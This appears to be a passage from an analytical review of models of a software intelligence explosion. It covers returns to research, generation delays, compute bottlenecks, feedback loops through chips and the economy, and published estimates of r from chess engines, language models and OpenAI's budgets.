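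These steps always bring one doubling. In a software intelligence explosion, later steps might bring more, because a larger automated workforce does the research. Li and colleagues model that case by adding a fixed delay to the standard equation, so that better software enlarges the workforce only after developers have deployed it. They prove that any fixed delay prevents a singularity, whatever the returns to research. If the returns r are above 1, growth eventually becomes doubly exponential, with the logarithm of A multiplied by r every delay period. With a delay of three months and r at 1.386, the number of completed doublings eventually doubles about every 6.4 months.

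The delay also slows finite gains. With their other values, which include an initial doubling time of about four and a half months, the equation without a delay gives a thousandfold gain in 16 months and a billionfold gain in 17. A three-month delay lengthens these times to about 33 and 49 months, even though returns are just as far above 1.

The proof assumes that all the extra labour arrives after a delay. If some improvements took effect immediately, the result would no longer follow.

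### How short the loop can get

Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times can approach zero. Designing a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing machines takes decades, and designing a better way to train a model takes months. An AI can take just seconds to rewrite its scaffold, the software that gives it tools and instructions. But the fastest kinds of improvement affect only a small part of what makes an AI good at research. A model that kept redesigning its own scaffold would probably soon run out of improvements unless somebody also changed the model. Eth and Davidson have considered that AIs could also shorten the training of their successors, but Ord expects those savings to run out too.

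Forecasters who expect a fast takeoff emphasise how short the software loop already is. AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* focuses on software because developers can use better algorithms "almost immediately" to train better AIs, while better hardware takes a long time to produce in quantity. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* also gives software the shortest delays, and chip production the longest because it needs new factories. But it attributes the software delay to training new models, and developers who apply a better algorithm immediately still have to wait for the training run to finish. The AI Futures Project later added this delay to its model.

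Adding researchers can't always shorten a step, just as a larger team may be unable to double an assembly line's efficiency in five minutes. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) extends that argument to AI experiments, where parts of a training run must wait for earlier parts. Extra chips allow more experiments to run at once, but they don't shorten any one of them.

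Trammell doesn't treat this as a fixed limit. Better tools, such as an accurate simulator of the assembly line, let more researchers work usefully at the same time, and research can improve those tools. The result depends on how fast they improve:

- If they keep up with the growth in research effort, the standard model's explosion goes ahead unchanged.
- If they improve faster than technology in general but more slowly than research effort, there is still an explosion, but a slower one.
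- If they improve only fast enough to sustain exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely.

So returns above 1 are necessary for an explosion in this model but not sufficient. Trammell says that researchers have barely studied how fast such tools improve, so it is too early to say which case applies to AI. He adds that automated researchers may be far easier to coordinate than people, because they can start with identical knowledge and share their code and records instantly. That could cause one large jump in how many can work together, but there would still be a limit on that number.

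### Four phases

If the generation time does have a minimum, and each pass improves A by about the same percentage, Ord expects an intelligence explosion to go through four phases:

1. People do the research, and A grows exponentially at human speed.
2. AI takes over more of the work, passes get shorter, and growth is faster than exponential.
3. Passes reach their minimum length, and A grows exponentially at machine speed.
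4. A approaches a ceiling and levels off.

The hyperbolic equation could describe the second phase well and still fail to predict the third. The shift to the third phase might be visible in advance, because growth rates would rise more and more slowly towards the end of the second.

Developers may already have entered the second phase. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that by August 2026 its AI systems were doing 26% of its internal AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. But this figure measures who does the work, and each pass could still take as long as before if training runs take up most of the time.

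The ceiling in the fourth phase could be below the highest intelligence that physics allows. Progress might stop at the best neural network that silicon chips can run, or earlier if the training data lack what a system needs in some subjects. Two explosions starting from different designs could therefore end at different levels.

In this sequence, returns start well above the threshold, but the singularity never comes. Someone who lived through it would see growth move from one exponential to a faster one, rather than stall or explode endlessly. How moderate this outcome is depends on the speed of the second exponential, which the argument does not determine.

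### What changes with the scale

The shape of a growth curve also depends on the units. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo, the standard rating system. But Elo is logarithmic, and 400 points correspond to a tenfold change in the odds of winning. A program that gains 100 points a year therefore multiplies its odds against a fixed opponent by about 1.8 every year, which is exponential growth. Ord argues that neither description is clearly the right one.

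The same history has an exponent p of 0 on the first scale and 1 on the second, so a threshold at p = 1 means little without a fixed scale. The scale is less arbitrary in models of software, because A measures the number of researchers whose work a given stock of chips can do, but intelligence itself has no comparable unit.

Measuring A on a different scale can turn faster-than-exponential growth into exponential or slower growth, but it is harder to create or remove a singularity this way. If A goes to infinity on some date, its logarithm does too. Either both scales have a singularity or neither does, as long as neither can rise without limit while the other stays finite.

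Some measures of AI don't meet that condition. One is the average time a system works before it makes a mistake. If the system fails in 1% of hours, the average is about 100 hours, and if it fails in 0.1% of hours, about 1,000. If it never fails, the average is infinite, but its reliability has only risen from 99.9% to 100%. Physicists call such an infinity, which comes from the choice of coordinates, a coordinate singularity. Early mathematical descriptions of a black hole contained one at the hole's outer boundary, and physicists took decades to establish what caused it.

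A real singularity in METR's time horizon or in efficiency could happen without making AI better than people at everything. The time horizon measures the length of the tasks that an AI can complete, and works somewhat like the time between mistakes. An infinite horizon would mean perfect reliability on the kinds of computer work in METR's tests, but the system might still be poor at learning from a few examples or on the job. Ord raises a similar doubt about efficiency. Much recent progress has come from training on problems whose answers a computer can check, and unlimited computing power might not help a system as much in subjects without such answers.

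### What local measurements can show

The integral covers every level of A up to infinity, but researchers can measure the curve only at levels AI has already reached. Beyond those levels, returns could rise or fall sharply. Ord concludes that without strong assumptions about the form of f, measurements over a finite range can neither confirm nor rule out a singularity.

Rising growth rates don't imply a singularity either. Suppose that A grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the third. If the pattern continued for a year, A would be about 310 times its starting value. The pattern never produces a singularity, because the growth rate rises by only ten percentage points a month, but a reader of the economic models might mistake it for hyperbolic growth.

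This conclusion is true of any forecast about infinity, but it is less discouraging for forecasts of the next few years. Returns measured over the last five doublings are relevant to the next five unless something changes abruptly. Ord counts returns above 1 as evidence for an explosion and returns below 1 as evidence against. He would also consider evidence about how the returns are changing and how far the generation time can fall. His warning about noise applies at any horizon. Measurements of intelligence are rough, and small differences near a borderline lead to very different long-run behaviour.

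### Whether the wider middle matters

Ord shows that the apparent gap between exponential growth and a singularity comes from one convenient equation. But the people who use that equation seldom predict a singularity. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, a 2026 paper by Davidson and three economists, defines "explosive" growth as growth faster than exponential, including doubly exponential growth. Ord objects that this definition blurs the difference between doubly exponential growth and growth that reaches a singularity. But the definition is reasonable for most practical purposes, since both kinds of growth would soon be too fast for any institution that had to respond.

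Chan and colleagues published their paper a month after Ord's and, according to Li and colleagues, drew on his discussion of the time between rounds of improvement. They treat the infinity in the equation as the point where the model breaks down. They predict that automated research could compress years of AI progress into months or less, which would still be possible with a minimum generation time of days or weeks. Ord agrees that the danger doesn't depend on a singularity. If automation only made research ten times faster, with no further acceleration, each year would still bring a decade of progress.

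So doubly exponential growth gives little reason to hope for a moderate outcome. It lies on the explosive side of the threshold at r = 1, and someone who believes in "stall or explode" can count it as an explosion.

The time each generation takes is a better objection to a forecast with two peaks. In the earlier example, software improved a billionfold within ten initial doubling times whenever r was above 1.17. Ten initial doubling times is under four months on Davidson and Houlden's assumptions. If each new model takes a month to train, only three full generations fit into that period, and each would have to make software a thousand times better. The upper peak would then be far less likely at that horizon, even for someone who is sure that r is 2.

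The peak could return at a longer horizon, unless forecasters are also unsure how short a pass can get. In Solomonoff's example, if the shortest pass takes between one week and six months, the billionfold gain is 4.4 to 17 years away, with no knife-edge in that range.

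## Compute bottlenecks and extra feedback loops

The threshold at r = 1 comes from a model in which research needs only researchers. In practice, AI researchers also need chips to test their ideas, and the supply of chips is fixed during a software intelligence explosion. Adding this constraint to the model raises the threshold. But AI can also help design better chips and earn money to buy more, and the threshold falls when the model includes those feedback loops. The same estimate of r can therefore be above or below the threshold, depending on which of these factors the model includes.

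### When extra researchers run short of experiments

Economists often describe how two inputs combine with a constant-elasticity formula. For AI research it is

F = [γK<sup>ρ</sup> + (1 − γ)L<sup>ρ</sup>]<sup>1/ρ</sup>

F is effective research effort, K is the computing power available for experiments, L is research labour (human or AI), and γ (gamma) is the weight on computing power. The exponent ρ (rho) equals 1 − 1/σ, where σ is the elasticity of substitution. If computing power becomes 1% cheaper relative to labour, a developer that minimises its costs will use σ% more of it per researcher.

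This formula also has a threshold, at σ = 1. Above 1, enough labour can make up for any shortage of chips. Below 1, a fixed stock of chips caps research effort, however many researchers there are. At exactly 1, the formula becomes the Cobb-Douglas function K<sup>γ</sup>L<sup>1−γ</sup>, and extra labour always helps but with diminishing returns.

To find the ceiling, let K and L both start at 1 and have equal weights. If ρ is −0.2 (σ is about 0.83), L<sup>−0.2</sup> shrinks towards zero as labour grows. That leaves 0.5<sup>−5</sup>, or 32, so unlimited AI labour makes research at most 32 times as fast. If ρ is −1 (σ is 0.5), it makes research at most twice as fast. The table shows how research effort approaches these limits.

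| Labour multiplied by | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.83 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.8 | 2.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 1,000 | 2.0 | 10 | 32 | 266 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.0 | 24 | 1,000 | 250,000 |
| No limit | 2 | 32 | No limit | No limit |

Again, the sharp change appears only in the last row. With ten times the labour, a σ of 0.83 gives almost the same result as a σ of 1, although only 0.83 implies a ceiling.

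However, acceleration ends well before research effort gets near its ceiling. With equal weights, a 1% rise in labour initially raises research effort by 0.5%. If σ is 0.83, this falls to 0.39% once labour has grown tenfold, and to 0.20% once it has grown a thousandfold. Progress speeds up only while r multiplied by this percentage figure (0.5 at the start) is above 1. So even if r is 3, acceleration stops when labour has grown 32-fold, with research effort only about four times its starting level.

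A bottleneck like this can still allow a lot of progress. Suppose automation multiplies research labour by 1,000 overnight, with σ at 0.83, r at 2 and λ at 1. Software progress immediately becomes about ten times as fast, then slows with every doubling. Ten doublings take about 4.4 times as long as a single doubling took before automation. If software had been doubling every three months, this thousandfold gain takes about 13 months, and by the end software is improving more slowly than it did before automation. Neither "stall" nor "explosion" describes this path well, and it doesn't require special values of σ or r.

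### What the companies' budgets suggest

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu try to estimate σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They use 27 observations from 2014 to 2024, each for one company in one year. For each, they estimate the number of staff, the average wage, the rental price of computing power and how much of it was used for research. They then check how far computing power per employee rose as computing power became cheaper relative to wages.

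They also work out what each range of σ requires for an explosion. In terms of λ and β, the conditions are:

- If σ is above 1, λ must be larger than β, which is the familiar condition that r be above 1.
- If σ is exactly 1, λ multiplied by labour's weight, 1 − γ, must be larger than β.
- If σ is below 1, β must be negative, so that ideas get easier to find as software improves.

Whitfill and Wu find the last condition fairly implausible. If it held, a fixed number of human researchers could set off an explosion without any help from AI.

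The first estimate of σ is 2.58, which means that labour can readily replace computing power. The second is −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

The estimates differ in what they treat as the input to research. The first uses raw computing power. Its price fell steeply relative to wages, and it took up a growing share of research costs, as one would expect if companies were replacing labour with something cheaper. The second uses experiments close in size to the largest models. Those models grew so quickly that the price of one such experiment rose faster than wages. Companies still spent a growing share of their research budgets on these experiments, which suggests that companies couldn't do without them. So the answer depends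 on whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments, which can't be determined from budgets alone.

The data are weak too. Whitfill and Wu had only one report of how OpenAI divided its computing power, for 2024, and they assumed that every company in every year used a third as much for research as for training. This assumption keeps the number of frontier-sized experiments constant, and they warn that it could make their second estimate badly wrong. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing power for research and development in 2024, with only about $500 million going to the final training of released models, so everything else received about nine times as much as final training. The two sources may define training differently. An error in the assumed ratio would affect σ if the true ratio changed over the decade, but not if it stayed constant.

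The first estimate isn't safely above 1 either, because it falls to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculate the price of computing power another way. They describe the results as qualitatively similar, but 1 is the decisive threshold in their own theory. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), which Whitfill and Wu co-wrote, calls these findings inconclusive.

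### Whether the bottleneck comes late

Tom Davidson answers the bottleneck argument by saying that a shortage of computing power would limit progress only late in an explosion, or that researchers would find ways around it.

Whether the compute bottleneck binds late depends mainly on labour's weight. If labour has a weight of 90% and computing power 10%, rather than 50% each, and σ stays at 0.83, the ceiling on research effort rises from 32 to 100,000. With r at 2, progress then keeps accelerating until labour has grown about 59,000-fold, and Davidson is right for nearly every practical purpose. With equal weights and the same r, progress never accelerates.

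The companies' spending suggests that computing power has a large weight. If a developer minimises its costs, the share it spends on an input equals the percentage by which output rises when that input rises by 1%. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. In the Cobb-Douglas case this share never changes, so we can correct for scarce chips by multiplying r by labour's share. With a share of one third, r has to be above 3 for an explosion. Epoch AI's central estimate for language models, which Tadepalli gives as 1.89, drops to 0.63 after the correction.

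That correction is large enough to reverse most optimistic readings of the evidence, but it's rough. It takes the split in spending between human researchers and chips from a period when developers were buying more and more of both, and assumes the same split would hold with a fixed number of chips and millions of AI researchers. Those conditions are far outside the range the budgets cover.

Davidson's other point, that researchers could get around the shortage, is harder to evaluate with numbers. Chan and colleagues suggest that researchers could get better at predicting a large model's behavior from small experiments, that software progress could reduce the computing power that experiments need, and that developers could turn to methods that rely less on computing power or need no experiments.

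These ways around the shortage can make an explosion possible only if they keep improving. Whitfill and Wu consider researchers who can learn as much from an experiment at a thousandth of frontier scale as from one at full scale. Those researchers can run a thousand times as many useful experiments. But if the factor stays at a thousand, it doesn't change the condition for an explosion, because it raises the ceiling only once. Automated researchers who kept getting better at extrapolating from small experiments would keep raising it.

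Small experiments can also mislead. Chan and colleagues point out that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings large gains in big training runs but relatively small gains in small ones. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme version of this dependence on scale, in which a model's capability is its training compute T multiplied by either T or the efficiency of its algorithms, whichever is smaller. If T stays fixed, capability can't exceed T<sup>2</sup> however good the algorithms get. Clever experimental design wouldn't relieve this limit, because the shortage is of computing power for training rather than for experiments.

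They also offer a less pessimistic reading of the same history. Developers may have found algorithms that work best at large scale because they expected to keep scaling up and had little reason to look for others. Automated researchers with a fixed stock of chips would have a strong reason to look, but past data can't show what they would find.

### Cheaper AI labour and a wider range of tasks

In the models so far, AI fully replaces human researchers, and the question is whether it has enough chips. Tadepalli considers the period when some research tasks still require people. His paper separates progress in capability, which is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from progress in efficiency, which is how much work a given amount of computing power does on those tasks.

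The tasks complement one another, so σ, which here measures how easily one task can replace another, is below 1. When the level of technology rises by 1%, efficiency rises by η% (eta) and the share of tasks left to people falls by μ% (mu). With the number of chips and human researchers fixed, an explosion requires both

λη/β > 1 and λμ/[(1 − σ)β] > 1

The first condition applies the old threshold to efficiency, because only efficiency gains increase the supply of AI labour. If an AI could do more tasks but needed just as much compute for each one, the same chips would have to cover more work. There would then be no extra labour to sustain progress as ideas get harder to find.

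The second condition is that people hand over tasks to AI quickly enough. Even with unlimited AI labour, the tasks still done by people would limit the speed of research. If σ is 0.5, research can go at most 100 times as fast as with people alone when AI can do 90% of the tasks, and at most 10,000 times as fast when it can do 99%. The limit keeps rising as the human share shrinks, so an explosion is possible with σ below 1 even if people never hand over the last task.

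For efficiency, Tadepalli divides an estimated growth rate of 0.92 a year by a growth rate of 0.86 in research staff, which gives his return of 1.07. (Both are continuous rates, so efficiency grows about 2.5-fold each year.) For capability, he uses METR's time horizon, the length of the tasks that an AI completes half the time. It has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and he attributes 46% of that growth to software. He estimates from task lengths in METR's tests that each doubling automates about 60% of the work that only people could do before. His return to capability is 3.45.

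The 95% interval for capability, 0.60 to 8.22, is even wider than the one for efficiency. Efficiency meets its condition in 56% of the simulations and capability in 85%. Both conditions are met in 49%, and these are the simulations that end in an explosion. In another 37%, capability improves fast enough but efficiency doesn't. Efficiency has the lower return in 80% of the simulations. Tadepalli considers this result more robust than the 49% because it depends only on which return is smaller, not on whether either exceeds 1.

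The estimate for capability assumes that METR's 96 tasks are a guide to all of AI research, and that an AI can do every task up to a certain length and none beyond it. Research tasks surely differ in ways other than length, and a long but routine job may be easier for an AI than a ten-minute judgement about which experiment to run. But the estimate has a generous margin for error. At the low end of the range that Tadepalli considers for task lengths, each doubling of the time horizon automates only 30% of the remaining human work, and the return to capability is still about 1.4 if nothing else changes.

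Tadepalli says the model omits computing power for experiments, which would use up the tiny margin for efficiency. If such computing power accounted for two thirds of research effort, as the division of costs suggests, the return of 1.07 would fall to 0.36 or less. The model also counts AI with better research judgement than any person only as an efficiency gain on tasks already automated, which could make an explosion look less likely than it is. So the 49% describes only part of the problem and is not the probability of an explosion.

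### How loops add up

Cunningham and colleagues provide a way to compare these models. Each link in a feedback loop has an elasticity, the percentage by which its output rises when its input rises by 1%. They multiply the elasticities along each loop and add the results for all the loops that run through software. The total is the growth exponent p, and progress accelerates if p is above 1.

The standard model has two loops, which contribute 1 − β and λ to the total. In this scheme, a bottleneck weakens one of the links rather than adding or removing a loop. The weakening is often gradual, so p can start above 1 and end below it.

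In one example from Cunningham and colleagues, progress hits a limit even without a shortage of chips or people. Suppose training a model involves two processes that use equal amounts of computing power, and AI is good at improving only one. Even if AI reduced that process's computing needs to zero, training would still require half as much computing power as before, so efficiency can at most double. Progress might accelerate sharply before reaching that limit, and anyone who extrapolated from the acceleration would expect an explosion. Cunningham and colleagues call these episodes "growth spurts" and think AI's uneven abilities are likely to cause them.

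They also try to determine which side of the threshold AI research is on now. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. They assume that r is 1 and estimate that one more point on the index takes about 15% more effective computing power, which makes the elasticity about 6.5. An explosion then requires each extra point to raise research productivity by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%.

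For comparison, Anthropic's engineers reported that AI had made them about four times as productive, after its models had gained 16 points. If each point raised productivity by the same percentage, the gain was 9% per point, which is below the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers overestimated the effect, which would make the true figure even lower, but also that the gain per point has been growing.

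The conclusion that research is below the threshold depends heavily on assuming that r is 1. At 9% a point, an r of about 1.8 would be enough for an explosion, and that is well within the range of published estimates. The calculation also averages over more than a year in which AI went from possibly not helping to doing a good part of the work, so it can miss a recent rise. The result is useful mainly because it turns the threshold into something a company could measure each time it adopts a new model.

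### Chips and money

Those calculations leave out two other ways AI can speed up its own progress. AI can do research in hardware and other fields, and advances there then help improve AI. It can also raise economic output, part of which pays for more computing power and research. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper by Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek, includes both.

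Suppose the supply of AI labour rises by 1%. This supply is the efficiency of AI software multiplied by the quality of chips and by their number, so a loop can work through any of the three. A simplified version of the paper's condition, with λ at 1, adds up how much each of them eventually rises in response:

f<sub>S</sub>/β<sub>S</sub> + f<sub>H</sub>/β<sub>H</sub> + e > 1

The first term covers software. If AI does a share f<sub>S</sub> of software research, 1% more AI labour raises research effort by f<sub>S</sub>%, and dividing by β accounts for ideas getting harder to find. The second term does the same for hardware. The third, e, covers the economic loop, in which AI labour raises output both directly and by improving technology in the rest of the economy, and the number of chips grows in proportion to output. If the three terms add up to more than 1, a 1% rise in AI labour leads to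 a further rise of more than 1%, and growth keeps accelerating.

The values of β are 1 for software, 0.2 for hardware and 3.1 for the rest of the economy. Suppose AI does the same share f of the work wherever it is used. The software term is then f, and the hardware term is 5f. The economic term is about 1.5f if ordinary capital, such as buildings and machines, earns a third of all income. These numbers give the following thresholds:

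| Where AI does the work | Sum of the terms | Share needed for an explosion |
|---|---|---|
| Everywhere | 7.5f | 13% |
| Software and hardware research | 6f | 17% |
| Hardware research only | 5f | 20% |
| Software research only | f | 100%, which only just reaches the threshold |

The last row is the usual form of the software intelligence explosion, and it is almost exactly at the knife-edge. With a β of 1, even full automation of software research gives an r of only 1. A little automation in other sectors is enough to cross that threshold. In the paper's simulation, AI does all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors, and growth reaches a singularity within six years. With that much automation, the terms add up to about 1.3.

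This is a serious problem for anyone who forecasts a stall because software returns look too low, since the other loops would also have to be weak or slow. Forethought considers both chip loops more likely than software to sustain accelerating progress alone. Its estimates, which are judgements rather than measurements, are about 50% for software, 65% for improvements in chip technology and 80% for the production of more chips.

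### Why a small automated share may not be enough

The surprisingly low 13% figure comes from two generous assumptions. The first is that tasks combine in Cobb-Douglas form (σ = 1). AI that does 13% of the work can then raise output without limit, even if people do the other 87% at the same pace as before. If tasks are instead complements, the human work becomes the bottleneck, and automating any fixed share below 100% cannot raise output without limit.

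Davidson and his co-authors conclude that bottlenecks don't overturn their result as long as the automation of tasks advances fast enough. Tadepalli's second condition gives an idea of how fast that might be. If σ is 0.5 and both λ and β are 1, the share of tasks left to people has to fall by more than 0.5% for every 1% rise in technology. To tell whether the condition holds, a forecaster needs to know the rate at which people hand over tasks, not just the percentage of the work that AI does now.

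The hardware β of 0.2 is the other generous assumption. It contributes 5 of the 7.5 in the first row of the table, and it reflects a long period in which chips improved much faster than chip research effort grew. If hardware ideas became as hard to find as software ideas, with a β of 1, the threshold for automation everywhere would rise from 13% to 29%, and the threshold for software and hardware together would rise from 17% to 50%.

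The simulated singularity is sensitive to the β for software. If that β is 1.5 instead of 1, the three terms in the simulation add up to 0.99, just below the threshold. A drop in the sum from 1.01 to 0.99 would not dramatically change the first few years of growth, for the same reason that an r of 0.95 looks much like an r of 1.05 for a long time. But it would reverse the conclusion of a paper that reports only whether growth is explosive.

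### Fast loops and slow loops

The condition also doesn't account for how long each loop takes. The hardware loop is much slower than the software loop because a better chip must be designed, manufactured and installed before it can be used for research. If a singularity happens within six years, there is time for only a few rounds of factory building before it.

The economic loop may be slower still, which is partly why Cunningham and colleagues leave it out of their calibration. Models of this loop often assume that computing power and data grow in proportion to output, but politics can hinder that growth. Cunningham and colleagues cite a count of at least 20 American data centre projects that developers cancelled in the first three months of 2026 because of local opposition.

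A smaller version of the economic loop is already fast. When a better model brings an AI company more revenue or investment, the company can rent or buy existing chips without waiting for the whole economy to grow. Cunningham and colleagues consider it self-evident that this is happening. This can speed up one company's progress considerably, but part of the gain comes from outbidding others for the same chips. Progress across all companies still depends on how many chips factories produce.

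Because the feedback loops run at different speeds, whether progress stalls or explodes depends on the period being forecast. Suppose the software loop contributes 0.8 to the sum, and chips and money contribute another 0.5. In the first months after automation, only software has time to respond, so progress slows down as it would with an r of 0.8. As more and better chips arrive over the following years, the full sum of 1.3 takes effect and progress speeds up again. Progress would therefore look like a stall over the first year and an explosion over the next twenty. Delayed neutrons caused a similar lag in Fermi's pile.

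## Estimates of the returns to software research

The strength of the software loop depends on r, which several researchers have tried to estimate from past human research. They can do this because the standard model uses the same r whether people or machines do the research.

Estimating r requires a measure of software progress, such as the yearly fall in the computing power needed for the same task, and a measure of research input, such as the number of researchers. If both have grown at steady rates for long enough, r is the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of the input.

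### From chess engines to language models

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, found their best data in the development of Stockfish, an open-source chess engine. Its developers estimate how many Elo points each new version gains. A gain of about 99 points is equivalent to doubling the engine's computing power, so Erdil and his co-authors could use 255 ratings from 2013 to 2024 to track software efficiency. They measured research input as the number of tests of proposed changes that the project completed each day.

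Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55% a year and the number of tests by 23%, so simple division gives an r of 2.4. But when Erdil and colleagues fitted the full equation to the whole series, they estimated r at 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. Division overestimates r here because Stockfish's progress had not settled to a steady rate. With the fitted values of λ (0.39) and β (0.48), a growth rate of 55% would be falling by about a sixth each year, towards the 19% that 23% growth in testing can sustain. In any young field, easy improvements may similarly make r look higher than it is.

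Epoch AI gives the chess estimate more weight than the others because its data are so detailed. But every test requires both computing power and an idea, so the estimate of 0.83 is the combined return to both, and the return to ideas alone could be lower.

For four other kinds of software, Erdil and colleagues had only an average rate of improvement over several years. The efficiency of image recognition, for example, doubled every 9 months from 2012 to 2022. They measured research input by the number of people who had published on each subject. One observation can't determine all the unknowns in the equation, so they started from a very broad belief about r, with a 90% interval from 0.03 to 37.5, and calculated how far the observation narrowed it.

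In a 2025 essay for Epoch AI, Ho and Whitfill applied the same method to language models, using the number of published papers as the input. They repeated the estimates for computer vision and reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). All three central values were above 1, and the value for language models was the highest.

Eth and Davidson mostly used Epoch AI's values but added an estimate for algorithms of all kinds. The median family of algorithms improved by 28% a year on large problems, while programming jobs and computer science degrees in the United States grew by about 7% a year, which suggests an r of about 4. They advise particular caution about this figure. Nearly half of the families hardly improved, so a slightly different selection could have put the median near zero.

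| Software | Measure of research | r | 90% interval | Includes 1? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess engine | Tests per day | 0.83 | 0.58 to 1.07 | Yes |
| Linear programming | Authors | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 | Yes |
| Computer vision | Authors | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 | Yes |
| Reinforcement learning | Authors | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 | Yes |
| Language models | Papers | 1.89 | Above 1 | No |
| SAT solvers | Authors | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 | No |
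| Algorithms in general | Jobs and degrees | About 4 | None given | – |

The chess interval follows from the standard error. SAT solvers check whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once. The estimate that seems to put returns to research on them clearly above 1 relies on a two-year doubling time that nobody measured directly. Erdil and colleagues inferred that doubling time from the usual two-year doubling time for hardware and a finding that better algorithms had helped at least as much as better hardware.

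A single observation is also not enough to test whether the equation fits, and such a test can fail even with plenty of data. For the American economy, Erdil and colleagues had 66 yearly observations and estimated r at about 0.25, but found no statistically significant effect of the number of researchers on productivity. For Stockfish, they did find a significant effect of testing on progress, though they warn that a different model might overturn this result.

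Eth and Davidson's best guess for AI software is an r of about 1 to 4, higher than most of the estimates in the table. They adjust the estimates upwards because these leave out two kinds of progress. Developers improve models after the main training (post-training), for instance by fine-tuning them or giving them tools, and new models can do things that old ones could not do at any price. Eth and Davidson think each could double r. The adjustment works only if the research effort behind the extra progress grew no faster than the effort already counted. Work on post-training started from almost nothing and grew quickly, so counting the people who did it should remove part of the increase in r.

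### One company's inputs

Paper counts are a poor guide to work inside AI companies, so Ho and Whitfill also made an estimate from OpenAI's computing power and staff. They assume that the two combine in Cobb-Douglas form, with a weight of γ on computing power. If progress is steady, then

r = g<sub>A</sub> / [γg<sub>K</sub> + (1 − γ)g<sub>L</sub>]

Here g<sub>A</sub>, g<sub>K</sub> and g<sub>L</sub> are the growth rates of software efficiency, computing power and staff. Ho and Whitfill put them at 1.1, 1.3 and 0.85. These are continuous rates, so software became about 3 times as efficient each year, while computing power grew 3.7-fold and staff 2.3-fold. They set γ, the share of research spending that goes on computing power rather than staff, at 0.67.

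Research effort therefore grew at 0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85 = 1.15, and r is 1.1/1.15, or 0.96. This is the return when computing power and staff grow together. In a software intelligence explosion only labour grows, so correcting for scarce chips multiplies r by 0.33, giving 0.32.

The next table changes one input at a time. The two alternatives for computing power come from Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, which estimated in November 2026 that spending on computing power was growing by a factor of 3 a year at OpenAI and 4 a year at Anthropic.

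| Change to the calculation | r | r with chips fixed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.96 | 0.32 |
| Computing power grows 3-fold a year | 1.08 | 0.36 |
| Computing power grows 4-fold a year | 0.91 | 0.30 |
| Staff grow 1.7-fold a year | 1.05 | 0.35 |
| Staff grow 3-fold a year | 0.89 | 0.29 |
| Compute share of 0.59 | 0.99 | 0.40 |
| Compute share of 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.23 |
| Compute share of 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.11 |
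| Software improves 2-fold a year | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Software improves 10-fold a year | 2.00 | 0.66 |

Ho and Whitfill consider compute shares between 0.59 and 0.75. The lower figure is based on $1 billion of research computing and $700 million of salaries in OpenAI's 2024 budget. If we instead use Epoch AI's estimate of $5 billion for all of OpenAI's research and development computing that year, the share is 0.88.

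Reasonable changes to the inputs keep r close to 1, and none raises it above about 0.4 when chips are fixed. The rate of software progress matters far more, and r exceeds 1 if software improves more than 3.2-fold a year, barely above the 3-fold rate that Ho and Whitfill assume. With chips fixed, software would have to improve 33-fold a year for r to reach 1.

The calculation also mixes populations and periods. The inputs come from one company between 2022 and 2025. The progress figure matches an estimate in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues), which used more than 200 evaluations of models from across the field between 2012 and 2023.

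### Uncounted research and unsteady progress

OpenAI's researchers also use ideas from elsewhere, and the calculation leaves out the work that went into them. Residual connections, which are standard in today's language models, owe much to work in computer vision. Ho and Whitfill think that academic staff and computing power have probably grown more slowly than those of the companies, so including them would lower the growth of research input and raise r. For example, if outside research supplied half of the growth in useful effort and grew at a rate of 0.3, total effort would grow at about 0.73 instead of 1.15, and r would be 1.5. Ho and Whitfill concede that few outside ideas may work at the scale of the largest models, in which case the correction should be smaller.

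Paper counts can bias the estimate of r in either direction. They leave out engineers who train models without publishing, so the estimate is too high if that kind of work has grown faster than publishing. But newcomers to a growing field may be less productive than the people already in it, in which case a count of authors exaggerates the growth in useful research and makes r too low. The choice of subject also matters, since a narrow topic starts from a small base and grows faster than the field around it.

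If progress isn't steady, dividing the growth rates gives too high an r when progress is slowing, as it did for Stockfish, and too low an r when progress is speeding up. According to MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL, Ho and Besiroglu's team found no evidence of slowing or speeding up in language models up to 2023. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* later reported an acceleration on three of four measures around the time reasoning models appeared, which points to a higher r. The correction may be small, since if the growth rate of software were itself rising by 10% a year, and β were 1, the true r would be about 0.09 higher than Ho and Whitfill's 0.96. Part of the acceleration may also have come from developers starting to use much more computing power for reinforcement learning and longer reasoning.

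The models of an explosion depend on how much less compute AI needs to run, but most of the estimates measure how much less it needs to train. Eth and Davidson explain why these can differ. If a better method achieves the same performance with a model half the size, the model takes half as much compute to run. It also needs half as much training data, so training takes a quarter as much compute. If all progress were of this kind, r for running efficiency would be half the r for training efficiency. For image recognition, however, the two kinds of efficiency improved at nearly the same pace, with one doubling every 15 months and the other every 16. Developers can also use gains in training efficiency to build a more capable model, which may help research more than extra copies of an old one.

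### How fast software has improved

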